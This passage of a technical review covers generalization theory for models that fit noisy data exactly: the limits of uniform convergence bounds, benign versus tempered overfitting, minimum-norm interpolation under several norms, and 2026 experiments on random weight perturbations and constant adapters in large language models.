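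Such bounds usually rest on uniform convergence. If a predictor is chosen in advance, its average loss on the training data is close to its expected loss by the law of large numbers. But training chooses the predictor using the data, so this argument doesn't apply. A uniform bound holds for every predictor in a class at once, for example all weight vectors of length at most B. It therefore holds for whichever of them training selects, and applying it doesn't require knowing exactly how the algorithm works.

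Noisy labels make useful bounds difficult to obtain for interpolating models. Their training loss is zero, but their expected loss cannot be below the noise level, so the capacity term in the bound has to cover the whole difference. Belkin gives an example with two classes in which a fraction q of the labels, in both training and test data, are coin flips. Even the best possible classifier gets q/2 of the labels wrong. For q = 0.8 that is 40%, while guessing gets 50% wrong. A useful bound must therefore fall between 40% and 50%, a factor of at most 1.25 above the best possible error, but typical bounds contain much larger constants and logarithms. In earlier experiments, kernel interpolators came close to the best possible error even with 80% of labels corrupted. Belkin found it hard to see how a capacity term could reflect the noise level so precisely.

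### Evidence that uniform bounds fail

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a further problem in experiments with neural networks. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example, until the networks classified 99% of the training data correctly by a wide margin. The test error fell with the number of training examples as n^(−0.43). The weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and two published norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds scaled better with the amount of data when the batches were larger.

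The growth in distance is expected, because fitting more labels requires moving the weights further. In the linear model from the earlier section on training, the weights move a distance of about √(2n), so a bound proportional to distance/√n would not improve with more data.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that uniform convergence fails in some overparameterised linear classifiers and neural networks, even for the smallest reasonable class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces. These classifiers all had test error at most ε, but a two-sided uniform bound, which limits the absolute difference between training and expected error, could not guarantee an error below 1 − ε.

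In linear regression, a few strong features can carry the signal while many weak features let the model fit the noise, with almost no effect on new predictions. If the features are independent Gaussians, reversing the sign of every weak feature in the training inputs gives a data set that was just as likely as the original. The model fitted to the original data used the weak features to add exactly the noise ε to each prediction. On the altered data these features subtract ε instead, so the model misses each label by 2ε and its average squared error is 4σ². Its expected loss on fresh data is still only about σ². A two-sided bound must allow for this difference of 3σ², even though the model predicts well.

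Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that this argument is limited because it concerns good models that look bad on some data set, whereas guaranteeing good predictions only requires showing that bad models rarely look good. Nagarajan and Kolter had partly anticipated this by showing that PAC-Bayesian bounds, a widely used family of one-sided bounds, also fail in their examples. They acknowledge that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

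Bartlett and Long then prove a broader result for the minimum-norm solution. It covers any bound on the excess risk that depends only on the fitted weights, the number of data points n and the desired confidence, provided the bound holds for a wide range of distributions and does not get much worse with slightly more data. For every such bound, there are simple distributions with Gaussian inputs for which the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time, for most values of n.

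Their proof compares two situations:

- In the benign one, inputs come from a continuous distribution with one strong direction and a huge number of weak ones. A test input never coincides with a training input, and fitting the noise does little harm.
- In the other, someone first draws a finite list of inputs from the same distribution, and all training and test inputs then come from that list. Many test inputs are therefore repeats of training inputs. If an input appeared once in training, the model predicts its noisy label exactly, and its expected squared error there is twice the noise variance. With a list as long as the training set, this affects about 37% of test inputs.

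When an input appears several times in training, the minimum-norm solution depends only on the average of its labels. Bartlett and Long merge the repeated inputs, choose the sample sizes at random in a suitable way, and adjust the noise in the benign case to match the averaging. The merged data and the fitted weights then have exactly the same distribution in both cases. A bound that uses only those weights cannot separate the two cases, so it has to be large enough for the harmful one, which makes it far too large for the benign one.

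### A bound for low-norm exact fits

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, rescue uniform convergence by narrowing the class. They consider only weight vectors that have length at most B and also fit the training data exactly. For Gaussian inputs and B ≥ ‖θ*‖, they prove that with high probability every such vector has an expected loss, noise included, of at most

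(1 + γ) × B² Tr(Σ)/n,

where γ shrinks to zero as n grows. Earlier results implied a bound of nearly this form, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors.

The missing constant is what makes the bound useful for noisy data, and it answers Belkin's doubt about the noise level. Fitting noise of variance σ² with many weak features of total variance T takes weights of squared length about nσ²/T. A sharper version of the theorem replaces Tr(Σ) with T if there are few strong directions. Multiplying the squared length by T/n then gives exactly σ². The norm itself therefore reflects how much noise the model has fitted. With the signal included, the bound for θ̂ becomes

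(σ + ‖θ*‖√(T/n))²,

apart from factors that approach 1 under suitable conditions on the weak directions. For σ = 1, ‖θ*‖² = 10 and T = n/1,000, this is 1.21, compared with a loss of 1 for the true weights.

The result does not contradict Bartlett and Long, because it uses information that their theorem excludes. Koehler and colleagues point to the training error as the crucial difference. On the finite list, repeated inputs usually have conflicting labels, so no weight vector can fit them all and the training error is positive, whereas in the benign case it is zero. A bound restricted to exact fits therefore applies only to the benign case. The result also assumes Gaussian inputs, which rules out the finite list.

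The bound also applies to exact fits other than the minimum-norm solution θ̂. When it is tight for θ̂, with a loss close to σ², any exact fit up to α times as long as θ̂ has a loss of at most about α²σ². For example, a solution 10% longer than θ̂ has a loss of at most about 1.21σ², regardless of which null-space direction is added to θ̂. This matters for training methods that end near θ̂ but don't reach it exactly.

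For isotropic features, however, the bound is correct but useless. There Tr(Σ) = p, and for θ̂ in a large system the bound is about ‖θ̂‖²p/n. Inserting the mean squared norm gives

‖θ*‖² + σ²p/(p − n − 1),

which is always greater than ‖θ*‖² + σ², the loss from predicting zero. In the first table's example, at p = 148, the bound is 13.1, while the true loss is 6.4 and predicting zero costs 11. Between p = 148 and p = 1,000, the squared norm falls eightfold, from 8.88 to 1.11, but the typical squared length of an input grows almost sevenfold, so the bound only drops from 13.1 to 11.1.

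The proven constants also limit the theorem's practical use. With the constant at 66, the largest value the paper allows, and a confidence of 75%, the sharper version applies only to data sets with more than about 20,000 points, even with just one strong direction. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for non-Gaussian data but leave that and the extension to deep networks open. In a 2026 monograph, Zhao still notes that uniform convergence bounds for interpolating models may be valid but numerically loose.

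## When does fitting the noise exactly do no harm?

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the true weights, which Bartlett and colleagues call benign overfitting. This can happen when the model fits the noise using directions in which the features hardly vary, so the noise has little effect on new predictions. Their theorem shows when the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly.

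### Two effective ranks

Sort the variances of the feature directions so that v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, and set aside the k largest. Two numbers describe the rest:

rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)/vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)²/(vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both numbers equal the count of those directions. Both are smaller if a few directions have much more variance than the rest.

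The first rank separates strong directions from weak ones. Let k* be the smallest k with rₖ at least bn, where the constant b depends on the tails of the features. Beyond k*, no single direction matters much, and together the weak directions act like the built-in ridge penalty described earlier. The second rank measures how thinly the weak directions spread the noise.

The theorem assumes that the features' coordinates along these directions are independent, and that they and the noise have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones. If k* exceeds a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant multiple of σ². Otherwise the noise adds, up to constant factors,

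σ²(k*/n + n/R),

where R is the second rank at k = k*. The lower bound holds whatever the true weights are. The upper bound has a further term for lost signal, of order v₁‖θ*‖²√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n.

The k*/n part is the usual price of estimating k* weights from n noisy labels. The n/R part comes from the weak directions. If their total variance is T, the weak weights that fit the noise are about X_wᵀε/T, so the weight in direction j has mean square nσ²vⱼ/T². On a new input, this weight adds vⱼ times its square to the squared error. Summing over the weak directions gives

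nσ² × (sum of vⱼ²)/T² = σ²n/R.

### Ten strong directions and a million weak ones

Take 1,000 data points, ten directions of variance 1 that carry all the signal, and a million directions of variance 0.0001. The weak directions have a total variance of 100. The first rank is 110 at k = 0 and still only 101 at k = 9, but it jumps to a million at k = 10. So k* = 10 for any b up to 1,000, and R is a million. The theorem's expression for the noise cost is

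σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000) = 0.011σ².

The effective ridge λₙ gives figures without unknown constants. It is about 0.1 here, so the solution keeps about 91% of each strong weight. Squaring the missing 9% gives a signal loss of about 0.8% of ‖θ*‖². Let D be the sum over all directions of the squared share kept, (vⱼ/(vⱼ + λₙ))². In large systems the error from noise approaches σ²D/(n − D), which is 0.0093σ² in this example. This is slightly below 0.011σ² because the effective ridge also shrinks the noise in the strong directions.

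The noise adds σ²/λₙ, or about 10σ², to the solution's squared norm. If ‖θ*‖ and σ are both 1, the solution is 3.3 times as long as the true weights, yet its excess risk is only 0.018, compared with 1 for predicting zero. The weak features fit almost all of the noise at each training point but add an error of only about 0.03σ on a new input.

Only the variance of the weak features changes in the next table. This is the same as measuring them in different units, and it doesn't change the true weights because those are zero for the weak features.

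| Variance of each weak feature | Signal loss, share of ‖θ*‖² | Noise cost | Noise part of ‖θ̂‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.011σ² | 991σ² |
| 0.0001 | 0.8% | 0.0093σ² | 9.9σ² |
| 0.001 | 25% | 0.0035σ² | 1.0σ² |
| 0.01 | 83% | 0.0011σ² | 0.10σ² |

From top to bottom, the solution gets shorter and its predictions get worse, so a solution need not be short to predict well. When the weak features have larger variance, small weights on them can fit the labels, including the signal, so the minimum-norm solution uses them instead of the strong features.

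### How narrow the benign range is

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero as n grows. These conditions are in tension because the variances must have a small total compared with n, yet fall slowly enough to leave many directions with similarly small variances.

With infinitely many features and a fixed covariance, few spectra satisfy both. If the k-th variance is k^(−α) with α above 1, the first rank is about k/(α − 1). It reaches bn only when k is about b(α − 1)n, so k* grows in proportion to n and the error from fitting noise does not vanish. At α = 1 the total variance is infinite. By the theorem, variances of the form 1/(k × logᵝ(k + 1)) are benign exactly when β > 1, which is also the condition for their total to be finite.

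Overfitting is benign in a much wider range of cases when the number of features is finite but grows faster than n. Suppose the original variances fall exponentially and every feature also carries a little independent noise of equal variance. Overfitting is then benign if the total variance of this noise is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. The ten-direction example is of this type, with weak features that carry no information about the labels and only absorb noise.

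### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many exact fits do some harm without being useless. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their expected error on new data as the number of data points goes to infinity:

- Benign: the error approaches the lowest possible error.
- Tempered: the error approaches a higher but finite value. In classification, this value is also below the error of random guessing.
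- Catastrophic: the error goes to infinity or, in classification, to that of random guessing.

Power-law variances give tempered overfitting. For variances k^(−α), the sum of squared shares D is about n(1 − 1/α), so the error from noise, σ²D/(n − D), is about (α − 1)σ². However much data there is, the noise adds about σ² to the error when α = 2 and 0.1σ² when α = 1.1. Mallinar and colleagues derive this factor for kernel regression and apply it to the Laplace kernel and to the tangent kernels of ReLU networks. For inputs in d dimensions, the excess error of these kernels levels off at a value of order 1/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and it overfits catastrophically.

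The type of overfitting also depends on how the number of features p grows with n. In an isotropic design, overfitting is catastrophic if p = n and tempered if p = 2n, where the excess risk is ‖θ*‖²/2 + σ². If p grows faster than n, the excess risk from noise vanishes, but overfitting is still tempered because the solution loses all of the signal.

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles with some labels flipped. Networks trained to an exact fit made more errors on new images when more labels were wrong, and the extra errors persisted as the training set grew. On handwritten digits, the same network was tempered when trained to an exact fit and benign when training stopped after one pass through the data.

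Later theory shows that dimension matters for networks too. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a result for two-layer networks trained on n data points, where the true label is the same for every input and noise flips some of the training labels. Overfitting is benign if the input dimension is at least of order n² log n (about seven million for n = 1,000), but only tempered in one dimension. *Deep lifts* (2026) allows an adversary to alter a fixed fraction of the labels. Its error bound for networks that fit the altered labels levels off at a value roughly proportional to that fraction, so the behaviour is again tempered.

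### One strong direction

How strong must a direction be for its signal to survive? Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, answer this for features with variance 1 + γ in one direction, called the spike, and variance 1 in every other direction. They let n and p grow with a fixed ratio c = p/n, and then let c grow. If the true weights have length 1 and point along the spike, their formula for the excess risk simplifies to

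(1 + γ) × c(c − 1)/(γ + c)² + σ²/(c − 1).

The first term is the lost signal. The table gives its value when there are 100 times as many features as data points, along with the error of predicting zero without noise.

| Spike strength γ at c = 100 | Lost signal | Error of predicting zero | Kind of overfitting as c grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | 1.94 | 2 | tempered |
| 100 (grows as c) | 25.0 | 101 | catastrophic |
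| 10,000 (grows as c²) | 0.97 | 10,001 | tempered |
| 1,000,000 (grows as c³) | 0.0099 | 1,000,001 | benign |

Increasing the spike strength γ first raises the error and then lowers it. The solution misses a share of about c/(γ + c) of the true weight, and the squared error is the square of this share times the variance 1 + γ. At first the variance grows faster than the squared share shrinks, but this reverses once γ exceeds c. The error tends to zero when γ grows faster than c².

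In the second row of the table, the error grows without limit because the labels grow, but the solution still removes about three quarters of the error of predicting zero. As the spike gets stronger, the lost signal also falls steadily as a share of that baseline error, so "catastrophic" is a misleading word for this row.

If the true weights are perpendicular to the spike, the lost signal is 1 − 1/c and overfitting is tempered, whatever the spike's strength. Alignment with the spike lowers the absolute error only when γ exceeds c(c − 2), which is 9,800 at c = 100. When the spike's variance grows in proportion to p, alignment always helps, and perfect alignment makes overfitting benign.

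Li and Sonthalia also study labels that depend differently on the spike and on the background variation in the features. For such labels, overfitting is never benign when the training and test data have the same distribution. This is partly because the model receives only the sum of the two components, so no linear predictor can reproduce the labels. In their experiments, alignment could also harm nonlinear models.

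### Minimising the sum of absolute values

So far the signal has survived only in directions where the features vary strongly, but minimising a different norm can recover it without relying on that variation. Basis pursuit, or the ℓ₁ solution, minimises the sum of absolute weights and is sparse, typically with no more than n non-zero weights. If there is no noise and the true weights are sparse enough, it recovers them exactly even from isotropic features, where the Euclidean (ℓ₂) solution loses most of the signal.

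The price is a slower dilution of noise. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove that for isotropic Gaussian features and sparse true weights, the excess risk of the ℓ₁ solution is close to

σ²/log(p/n).

This result refuted a conjecture that the error would not vanish. It requires p to grow somewhat faster than n but slower than exponentially. Kur and Pathak later derived the same rate from a geometric argument about random polytopes.

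With 400 data points and 20,000 features, noise adds about 0.26σ² to the error of the ℓ₁ solution, compared with 0.02σ² for ℓ₂. Halving the ℓ₁ figure requires squaring the ratio p/n, which here means going from 20,000 features to a million. However, the ℓ₂ solution loses 98% of ‖θ*‖². If a single true weight equals 1 and the rest are zero, these formulas give ℓ₁ the lower error as long as σ² is below about 4. Wang, Donhauser and Yang simulated this case. The error of the ℓ₁ solution rose with the noise as predicted, while that of the ℓ₂ solution was high and hardly changed.

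Minimizing an ℓ_q norm with q between 1 and 2 can give a smaller error than minimizing either of the two norms above. The ℓ_q norm is the q-th root of the sum of |θⱼ|^q, so those two norms are the cases q = 1 and q = 2. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, recount an earlier theorem for isotropic Gaussian features and a single non-zero true weight. With p = n² and q slightly above 1, the error falls like σ²/n up to logarithmic factors, whereas the ℓ₁ error falls only like σ²/log n. The slightly larger q still favours sparse weights but spreads the noise over more features. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in a companion to Kur and Pathak's paper subtitled *The Role of 2-Uniform Convexity*, prove sharp bounds of this kind for features that need not be Gaussian, such as random signs.

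### General norms and non-Gaussian data

The division into strong and weak directions carries over to other norms. For q between 1 and infinity, Adamczak and colleagues split the features into a block used to estimate the signal and a block that absorbs the noise. On the first block, the solution behaves like a regression with an explicit penalty, but it estimates nothing on the second. For overfitting to be benign, the first block must be small compared with n, the signal in the second must be negligible, and the second must have a high effective rank. At q = 2, their conditions match the known necessary and sufficient ones.

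These results do not require Gaussian data. For q up to 2, the noise needs only a finite fourth moment, and the features need slightly more than 2q′ finite moments, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. That is just over four moments for q = 2 and just over 22 for q = 1.1, and the number grows without limit as q approaches 1.

In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir give conditions that are easy to apply to the earlier example. Take k strong features and m weak ones of variance v, with independent coordinates and tails no heavier than Gaussian. If the strong features carry all the signal and q is above 1, overfitting is benign when n is much larger than

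v × m^(2/q′) × k^max(2/q − 1, 0)

and much smaller than m^min(2/q′, 1). The next table evaluates both limits for ten strong features and a million weak ones of variance 0.0001.

| Norm | n must be far above | n must be far below | Does n = 1,000 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest entry) | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | no |
| ℓ₂ | 100 | 1,000,000 | yes |
| ℓ₁.₅ | 2.2 | 10,000 | yes |
| ℓ₁.₁ | 0.008 | 12 | no |

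The ℓ∞ norm fails because it depends only on the largest weight, so a solution can use all the weak features and still have a small norm. A million weak features can fit labels of variance 1 with no weight larger than about 0.004. The minimum-norm solution therefore keeps the strong weights at or below about 0.004 as well, and loses nearly all the signal. This matters for optimisers such as Adam, which can favour solutions with a small largest entry. The problem would disappear if the weak features had much smaller variance.

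Near ℓ₁ the difficulty is instead that the solution may concentrate the noise in too few features. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, since the isotropic example with q slightly above 1 is benign without meeting them.

At q = 1, the distribution of the features can determine whether overfitting is benign. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case with one feature equal to ±1, a huge number of weak features equal to ±s, and true weights of zero. For suitable noise of variance σ², every minimum-ℓ₁-norm solution has an excess risk of at least σ²log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, and this bound grows with the sample size n. Gaussian features with the same covariance can give benign overfitting.

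The difference comes from how large the weak features' weights must be to fit a list of residuals. With more than 2n × 2ⁿ random-sign features, every possible pattern of signs across the data points is likely to appear as a column. The smallest sum of absolute weights that fits the residuals is then the largest absolute residual divided by s. For Gaussian features, this sum is instead proportional to the Euclidean length of the residuals. Minimizing the sum with random-sign features therefore means setting the strong weight to reduce the largest absolute residual, so one extreme noise value can pull that weight far from its true value.

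This construction requires about 42 million features even for 20 data points. At ordinary sizes, in simulations with 400 data points, Wang, Donhauser and Yang found nearly the same ℓ₁ error for random signs, Gaussian features and skewed log-normal features. But ℓ₁ can also do badly with far fewer features if they depend on one another. Barzilai and Shamir fitted 75 data points with 2,000 cosine waves of a single input and found that the ℓ₁ fit was clearly worse than the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ fits.

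### Noise stored and noise expressed

Exact fits can differ this much in their predictions even though they all contain the same noise. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) measures this difference in a way that also covers classifiers without weights in the usual sense. Stored noise is the information about the training labels that one can recover from the trained model, beyond what the inputs reveal. Expressed noise is the part that affects predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou measures expressed noise at an input x by retraining the model on many fresh samples and computing the entropy of its predictions at x, which is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

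Nikolaou proves that every classifier that fits its training labels exactly stores the same amount of noise, n × H(Y|X) bits, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about a label when the input is known. The amount of stored noise therefore cannot distinguish good exact fits from bad ones.

In the main example, the input has one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant binary features. The informative feature determines the correct label, and noise flips 10% or 20% of labels, depending on that feature's value. Each of the 4,096 training labels carries 0.595 bits of noise, so every exact fit stores about 2,437 bits of noise.

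| Learner | Expressed information (bits per prediction) | Excess error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Full decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

One learner stores the training labels in a lookup table. For an input that is not in the table, it takes a majority vote among training points with the same value of the informative feature. New inputs rarely match a stored one, so the learner rarely outputs the wrong labels it has stored. The nearest-neighbour rule instead copies the label of the nearest training point, even when that label is wrong.

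For two classes, Nikolaou gives an exact formula for the excess error. At an input where the learner's most frequent prediction is the best one, the excess error is the probability that the learner predicts the other class, times the gap between the two class probabilities. Inputs where the most frequent prediction is wrong add a separate term, which Nikolaou calls modal bias. Benign overfitting requires both the expressed information and the modal bias to vanish. If only the expressed information remains, overfitting is tempered.

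Nikolaou calls an exact fit catastrophic if it has lasting modal bias. Mallinar and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a classifier that is consistently wrong on 1% of inputs could still count as tempered.

For minimum-norm regression, a prediction is a real number and could carry unlimited information, so Nikolaou adds Gaussian noise to it before measuring. With the inputs held fixed and added noise of standard deviation s, the expressed information at x is

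½ log₂(1 + (σ²/s²) × ‖(X⁺)ᵀx‖²).

At a training point, ‖(X⁺)ᵀx‖² is exactly 1, so the result is half a bit when s = σ. At a new input in the example with a million weak features, the squared norm averages about 0.0093, which gives about 0.007 bits. As s grows, the formula reduces to the error from noise that Bartlett and colleagues had already analysed, so for linear regression the account only restates their conditions.

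Its practical use is choosing between models without extra labels. One trains each candidate separately on two halves of the data and picks the candidate whose two versions agree most on new inputs. On 15 real data sets with noisy labels, the accuracy gap between the chosen model and the best candidate was 60% smaller with this rule than with a held-out validation set. In regression, the rule works well only when the candidates lose similar amounts of signal. For example, with 1,000 data points and a million isotropic features, two minimum-norm fits would agree closely because both predict almost zero everywhere.

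## Do today's large networks have solutions close by?

In a random linear system with many more unknowns than equations, training ends close to where it started. Large language models have billions of weights, which are first trained at length on general data. Developers then adapt the models to particular tasks by training them further from these pretrained weights. If the models behaved like the linear system, weights that do well on a new task should lie near the pretrained ones. Experiments from 2026 suggest that they do, but the experiments measure how often a random change to the weights helps, not the distance to the nearest exact solution.

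### Random changes to pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ = 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In their code, blocks of weights with the same shape received the same noise, but in a later check on one model and one task, independent noise gave a similar accuracy. They define the solution density as the probability that such a random change Δ raises the model's score S on a task by at least a margin c:

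P[S(θ + Δ) ≥ S(θ) + c].

The density rose with model size for every margin tested. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of 500 changed models that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

A change with no systematic effect would match or beat the original about half the time, because chance affects which questions it gets right. The rise to around 60% therefore shows mainly that larger models tolerate noise better. The share of changes that improve accuracy by a given margin, such as 5%, also rises, which is stronger evidence that useful changes become more common.

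Gan and Isola also scored 500 changed models on seven tasks and found that the rankings on different tasks became less alike as the models grew. They conclude that the changed models are specialists, which gain on one task and lose on others. Their measure, one minus the average correlation between rankings, equals 1 when the rankings are unrelated and exceeds 1 only if gains on some tasks tend to come with losses on others. A linear model also gives unrelated rankings when the tasks' gradients are nearly perpendicular, because a change made of independent Gaussian numbers has independent components in perpendicular directions.

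A much smaller experiment shows that the density of improvements depends on what a network has learned, not only on how many weights it has. The network's task is to predict the next value of a curve, and the test is whether any of 1,000 random changes to its weights makes it continue a straight line correctly. Without pretraining, small changes hardly alter the predicted curve, and larger ones alter it without producing good continuations. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, some changes make the network continue the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already continues the line almost perfectly, and random changes don't improve it.

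The pair turned random guessing into a training method. It tries 5,000 random changes, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among the 50 resulting models. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, and with evolution strategies (ES), which move the weights step by step towards the random changes that score best. All methods used the same amount of training computation.

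| Model and task | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, chemistry | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B base, programming | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

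The comparison gives random search an advantage because it combines 50 answers while each of the other methods gives one. When the other three methods also combined 50 answers, they reached about 79% on the first task. Some of the gain also came from formatting answers correctly. In a separate test on GSM8K, with a checker that rejected badly formatted answers, the 3-billion-weight model reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong.

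### Improvements, exact fits and distance

An improved score is a much weaker requirement than an exact fit. An exact solution can be very close by and still be almost impossible to hit at random. Suppose a random change to a linear model shifts the prediction at each data point by an independent standard Gaussian amount, and every prediction needs to rise by 1. The chance of landing within 0.1 of the target is 4.8% for one data point and about one in 14 trillion for all ten of a set of ten. These chances do not depend on the number of weights. With 10,000 independent features of variance 1, the random change has length 1, while the shortest exact correction for the ten points has length 0.03.

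A better score is easy to reach by comparison. If S varies smoothly, a small change Δ in the weights alters it by about ∇SᵀΔ, where ∇S is the gradient of the score. If Δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, independent for each weight, the change in score is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ‖∇S‖, so half of all small changes help. The density at margin c is the probability that the score improves by more than c. If a longer gradient turns c from two standard deviations into one, the density rises from 2.3% to 16%. Under this linear approximation, the density can therefore grow with model size, but a larger number of weights does not by itself imply that it will.

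A Gaussian change to the weights with fixed τ has length close to τ√p, so it grows with the number of weights p. With τ = 0.001, the length is about 22 for 0.5 billion weights and 179 for 32 billion. In the linear model, by contrast, the distance to the nearest solution falls or levels off as p grows, depending on the units of the features.

Whether a distance of 179 counts as "nearby" depends on the size of the weights. A layer with m inputs typically starts with weights of size about 1/√m, so noise of 0.001 is 3% of a weight's size for m = 1,000 and 7% for m = 5,000. Training changes these sizes, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the larger models were also changed more relative to the size of their weights.

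### Do the gains come from the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from random search and then got similar gains without changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and they added a random number to each score. Each member of the ensemble used its own fixed set of random numbers for every question and at every step. Selection and voting worked as before.

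With 1,000 candidates, this raised the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B Instruct on a set of competition maths problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. Changing all the weights gave 74.7% with 1,000 candidates and 80.7% with 5,000. When both methods used 5,000 candidates, the difference between them was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Random output scores did better in three of the remaining six and worse in three.

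Voting explains much of the gain. On Countdown, sampling 50 answers from the unchanged OLMo model and taking the most common one scored 92.1%, compared with 91.7% for a vote among the models selected after random weight changes. Averaging the weights of those selected models instead scored 68.4%, compared with 66.6% for the original model. As in the linear model, independent random changes mostly cancel when averaged. Selection on examples matters more for weaker models, whose sampled answers are too often wrong for a vote to help.

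Dufour and colleagues also tested directly how close to linear the model is around its pretrained weights, by comparing the exact effect of random weight changes with the first-order approximation, which also defines a linearised network. The table shows how often the approximation reproduced changes in the model's top-ranked token on Countdown.

| Noise per weight | Token changes reproduced |
|---|---|
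| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The linear approximation is fairly good at a noise scale of 0.001, which Gan and Isola used to measure density, but clearly worse at 0.002 and 0.003, which their search also used. The test covers only random changes. Training picks special directions, in which the approximation could fail at smaller or larger changes than in a random direction.

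Dufour and colleagues show that the gains from the voting method are weak evidence for useful structure near the pretrained weights, since a model with frozen weights produces them too. They do not rule out such structure, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, while the density measurements go up to 32 billion.

### A constant push

A different explanation starts from what fine-tuning does. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weight matrices and adds a trained low-rank matrix to each. They split its effect into an average over all inputs and a part that varies with the input. Keeping only the average preserved 85% of the accuracy gain.

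They then trained the average directly. Their adapter learns one vector per layer and adds it to that layer's output for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, it reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the adapter has about 40,000 adjustable numbers and LoRA has 9.2 million.

Splitting LoRA's effect into an average and a remainder gives weaker evidence than these accuracies. LoRA kept 61% of its gain with the average effect removed, so neither part is essential. The effects on different inputs also point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91 to their common mean, but a LoRA with random weights already gives 0.84. The constant adapter's success is stronger evidence because it adds the same vectors to every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions must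 come from computations the frozen model can already do.

Gröger and colleagues propose that a random weight change improves a task when it happens to move the model into the region where the right behaviour appears. To measure these regions, they scaled and rotated trained vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input. On average, at least half the gain remained when they scaled a vector by any factor between 0.61 and 1.86, or rotated it by up to 50°.

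Next they tried 300 random weight changes per model, kept the best 20 and tested those on new examples. This search found lasting improvements on GSM8K in 12 of the 18 models, but on any of the nine behaviours in only eight. In those eight models, it succeeded for none of the cases with the narrowest regions and for 17% of those with the widest. It found no improved version of any model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions.

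The correlation between region size and success was moderate, at 0.43. The measured regions cannot include all the directions that work, because in 1,000 dimensions fewer than one random direction in 10¹¹⁵ lies within 50° of a given direction. If random weight changes push a model in roughly random directions, the successful changes must push it in directions far from the trained vector. The measured width then indicates how much deviation from that vector a task tolerates, not the probability that a random change succeeds.

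How well the constant adapter works depends heavily on pretraining. Gröger and colleagues tested saved versions of one 7-billion-weight model, OLMo 2, on 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model answer in at least 40 of them, but the constant adapter could do so in only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the constant adapter worked in 38 to 41. The number of weights, p, was the same throughout, so no law that depends only on p could explain the difference.

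A constant push also can't teach the model every task. On an artificial task with three possible answers, where the correct one depends on the number of vowels in the input, it stayed close to chance in all four models tested. A larger LoRA, tried in two of these models, reached 52% and 55% accuracy.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

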